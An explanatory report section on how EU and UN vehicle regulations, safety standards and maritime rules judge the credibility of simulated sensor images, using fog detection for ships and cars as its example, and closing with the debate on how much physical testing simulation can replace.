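Mild conditions can also make a simulator look better than it is. At the simulated junction in Eindhoven, the larger detector's simulated scores were fairly close to the real ones by day, even in rain, but its simulated score on a dry night was far too low. A developer with only the daytime results might have concluded that the simulator was equally reliable in bad conditions.

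In the fog example, the developer would do better to include pairs in fog somewhat thicker than the claim allows. With pairs at 800 m visibility as well as at 1,000 m and above, the claim's limit lies inside the range the developer has checked. With pairs only from 2,000 m and above, the developer would have to extrapolate to the most difficult part of the claim.

### What the EU requires of a simulator

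The rules for road vehicles are the most detailed of those discussed here. In the EU, manufacturers need official approval for each type of vehicle. Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles and allows manufacturers to use simulation, track tests and road tests as evidence. Simulation alone is not enough, because the approval authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of tests. In one, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h, and in another, a cyclist dummy crosses at 15 km/h.

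The minimum scenarios mostly describe traffic situations such as lane changes, junctions and obstacles, and none of them requires fog. The regulation does require manufacturers to show that the vehicle's perception copes with adverse conditions, and the test cases must cover environmental influences. A manufacturer could still gather most of its physical evidence on clear days and most of its evidence about fog in a simulator.

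A separate part of the regulation sets out how to assess the credibility of a virtual toolchain, the set of programs that together produce the simulation. Ships are outside its scope, but it is easy to apply to the lookout:

| Requirement for the manufacturer | Possible meaning for simulated fog |
|---|---|
| Define the scope and limitations of the models | State the visibility, light and distances for which the images are valid |
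| Justify the tolerance between simulated and real results | Explain why a difference of two percentage points in the miss rate is acceptable |
| Find the parameters with the greatest influence | Vary fog density, exposure and noise one at a time |
| Make random models repeatable | Store the settings that reproduce the same noise |
| Quantify the uncertainty due to modelling assumptions | Compare the fog equation with light traced through a volume of fog |
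| Trace each result to a version of the simulation | Record the renderer, sensor model and settings behind every image |

The manufacturer collects this evidence in a "simulation handbook". The authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests to check the toolchain, but it is not allowed to substitute its own judgement of the simulation team's expertise for the manufacturer's.

These rules apply to camera models as well as to models of steering and brakes, and they list detection rate as a possible measure for comparing simulation with reality. They have no separate requirements for images from generative models and set no numerical limit on the difference between simulated and real results. They also don't prohibit training the vision system on images from the same toolchain, so an authority that wants to know whether the training and test images share a generator has to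 ask.

The regulation addresses validation in mild conditions, but it requires more than the evidence can usually show. The manufacturer must choose enough validation scenarios for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". The regulation doesn't explain how to demonstrate this. For the junction in Eindhoven, good agreement by day and in rain would have been weak evidence that the toolchain performed in the same manner at night.

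Another rule requires manufacturers to estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, model parameters and model structure, calculate how much it affects the result, and add a safety margin if the uncertainty is large. For example, a developer might simulate 1,000 m visibility using fog density measurements that show only that the true figure is between 800 m and 1,200 m. A ship 500 m away would then keep between 9% and 20% of its contrast. To support a claim for 1,000 m, the developer could require the lookout to pass the test at 800 m.

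How much this margin lowers the score depends on where the lookout's performance begins to collapse. In Feng and colleagues' rendered haze, a detector's score fell only slightly between 1,000 m and 800 m, so a 20% margin would have made little difference. Starting from 800 m, the same margin leads to 640 m, which is in the range where the score collapsed. Testers who use a fixed percentage therefore still need to find where the score falls steeply.

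After approval, the regulation also requires the manufacturer to show each year that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with the earlier assessment. If the manufacturer changes the system because of a newly discovered serious safety problem, it must report this within a month and describe any scenario it had not anticipated. These reports can reveal effects that nobody modelled, but only after those effects have caused problems on the road.

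The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published an interpretation of the regulation that includes technical guidance on assessing virtual toolchains. More vehicles may soon depend on this kind of evidence. The 2022 rules limited approvals to small series, with no more than 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. An amendment of March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, is now in force. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks European law, it starts to lift this limit with automated valet parking, in which cars park themselves.

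### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for driverless systems. The forum adopted two texts because countries follow two different agreements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and a parallel global technical regulation is for a wider group that includes the United States.

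The vote did not bring Regulation 185 into force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless countries object within six months of the notice. That period can't end before late January 2027. For the global technical regulation, by contrast, each country decides through its own procedures how much to incorporate, and may decline if it gives the reason in writing, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency.

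Both texts centre on the safety case. They rely more on it, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, an online catalogue of vehicle rules. Virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). These requirements grew out of earlier UN guidelines on testing, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) describes experts turning those guidelines into legal provisions. UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance (also available on EUR-Lex) has a similar annex on virtual toolchains.

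As in the EU rules, the requirement applies to the whole toolchain, which produces synthetic camera images among other things. Shortly before the vote, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) listed a proposed new paragraph for the global regulation that would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. For a fog simulator, the most useful entry would be the lowest visibility at which the manufacturer had compared simulated images with real ones.

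After studying the safety case, an assessor can order further tests to confirm it. A European Commission proposal of April 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would allow virtual tests for this purpose if they are within the toolchain's scope and capability. Another proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the assessor point out missing situations and ask the manufacturer for more evidence, including tests at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain. These tests would also have to stay within the toolchain's limits. If a simulator can't show rain on the windscreen, for example, the assessor would need a physical test for that condition.

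Guidance on how to apply both regulations is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a version that experts expected to restructure and refine for a UN working party's session in September 2026. Until the guidance is final, manufacturers and authorities have to decide for themselves what counts as enough evidence of credibility.

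### Technical standards and aviation guidance

Voluntary standards give more guidance on the safety argument as a whole than on individual images. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without any component breaking down, for example when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in glare. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. The developer has to show that the risk from both known and unknown hazards is acceptably low. Simulation is better suited to known hazards, because someone has to describe a scene before a renderer can produce it.

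ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, including the data used to develop and test it. The American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles and lists topics the case must address, without prescribing particular road tests. Neither document sets a numerical limit for how far a synthetic test image may differ from a real one, so the developer has to choose a limit and defend it.

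In its guidance on machine learning for aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to keep test data independent of training data. For a runway detector, a natural way to do this would be to use different airports for training and testing. *LARD 2.0* did so, and the X-Plane detector still did badly on images from other sources, so independent images are not enough without some check on the generator.

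### The rules for ships

Rules for ships are less specific. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) plans a code for autonomous ships that will be voluntary at first and mandatory later. Bolbot and colleagues explain that the IMO proposed goal-based standards for these ships in an earlier review of its regulations. Such standards start with a general goal, from which the functions a system needs are derived and then checked against more detailed rules. A goal such as detecting every object that could cause a collision doesn't specify how many foggy images a developer must test the system on, or how closely those images must match real fog.

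Class societies, which set technical rules for ships and inspect them, could provide more detail. According to Murray and colleagues, the guidelines for autonomous ships in 2022 relied mainly on risk assessment and did not address AI in detail. DNV, a Norwegian class society, had separate guidance on data-driven models but did not connect it to the approval of AI on autonomous ships.

Bolbot and colleagues compared guidelines from five classification societies with the IMO's rules for human lookouts and derived 17 requirements for an electronic lookout. They include a 360-degree view, because an officer can walk around the bridge. The requirements describe in general terms what the lookout must do. A developer could use them to write the claims in a safety case, but would still have to decide what evidence from synthetic images is good enough.

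The audit procedure by Koch and colleagues is more concrete, since it specifies who obtains the test data and how to check it, but it is a proposal to one national authority. They recommend that test institutions agree on international standards for measures and success criteria, so that each manufacturer doesn't have to invent its own.

### How much weight should simulation carry?

The argument for making simulation a main source of evidence is that physical tests can cover only a tiny part of the possible situations and can't safely include many of the most dangerous ones. VVM (2023), a German research project on testing automated vehicles, considers it necessary to move much of the testing into simulation because the space of possible parameters is unlimited.

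Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* goes further, arguing that under the new UN regulation miles driven are not evidence, and that manufacturers must instead show that their scenarios cover the operational design domain. There is good reason to prefer coverage to miles, since a million miles on dry motorways would reveal little about fog. But Foretellix sells software for simulated testing, so it has a commercial interest in this reading. Real driving also remains part of the evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global regulation, describes validation as a combination of track tests, real-world tests and simulation.

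Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, is more cautious about simulation. He has long argued that much of the risk comes from a very large number of rare surprises. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of surprise that make a lookout fail, and each occurs in one encounter in a million. Together they cause a failure in one of every 1,000 encounters. In 10,000 encounters at sea, the lookout would meet about ten surprises, probably all different. Fixing those ten faults would lower the failure rate only from 0.1% to 0.099%. Tests in a simulator that contains none of the 1,000 surprises would show a failure rate of zero.

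Defenders of simulation can reply that real driving is also a poor way to deal with this problem. Ten surprises in 10,000 encounters give engineers little to learn from, but they could render many variations of each one and look for related faults. If every surprise at sea led them to repair 20 kinds of fault, the failure rate would fall to 0.08%. A generator can also produce hazards that nobody has recorded, like the tornado and the elephant in Waymo's examples.

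Koopman thinks developers can use simulation, but should state the simulator's assumptions and use more realistic tests to check them, rather than just to repeat a sample of the simulated scenes. For a fog simulator, this would mean measuring whether real fog is as uniform as the simulated fog and whether the camera's noise matches the sensor model. If fog on the route is patchy, every result that depends on uniform fog needs to be reviewed, including the passes.

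Nora Harlammert, a consultant at the simulation company dSPACE, holds a similar view. She told Autonomous Vehicle International that conventional testing no longer suits automated driving because there are too many scenarios, but that virtual testing needs a continuous supply of real-world data, and parallel real tests to check that the results still match. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules but cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that they do not definitively validate the technology.

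The two sides therefore agree that simulation needs real data, but disagree on how much physical testing it can replace. UN experts are now discussing whether manufacturers could choose virtual tests instead of physical ones under other vehicle regulations. According to a meeting summary on GlobalAutoRegs, Britain and the European Commission have proposed an approach based on Regulation 185, and the carmakers' association OICA has presented an alternative with several layers of testing. The participants have not yet settled how to define levels of credibility, what safety margins to require, or what qualifications authorities need to judge a simulation.
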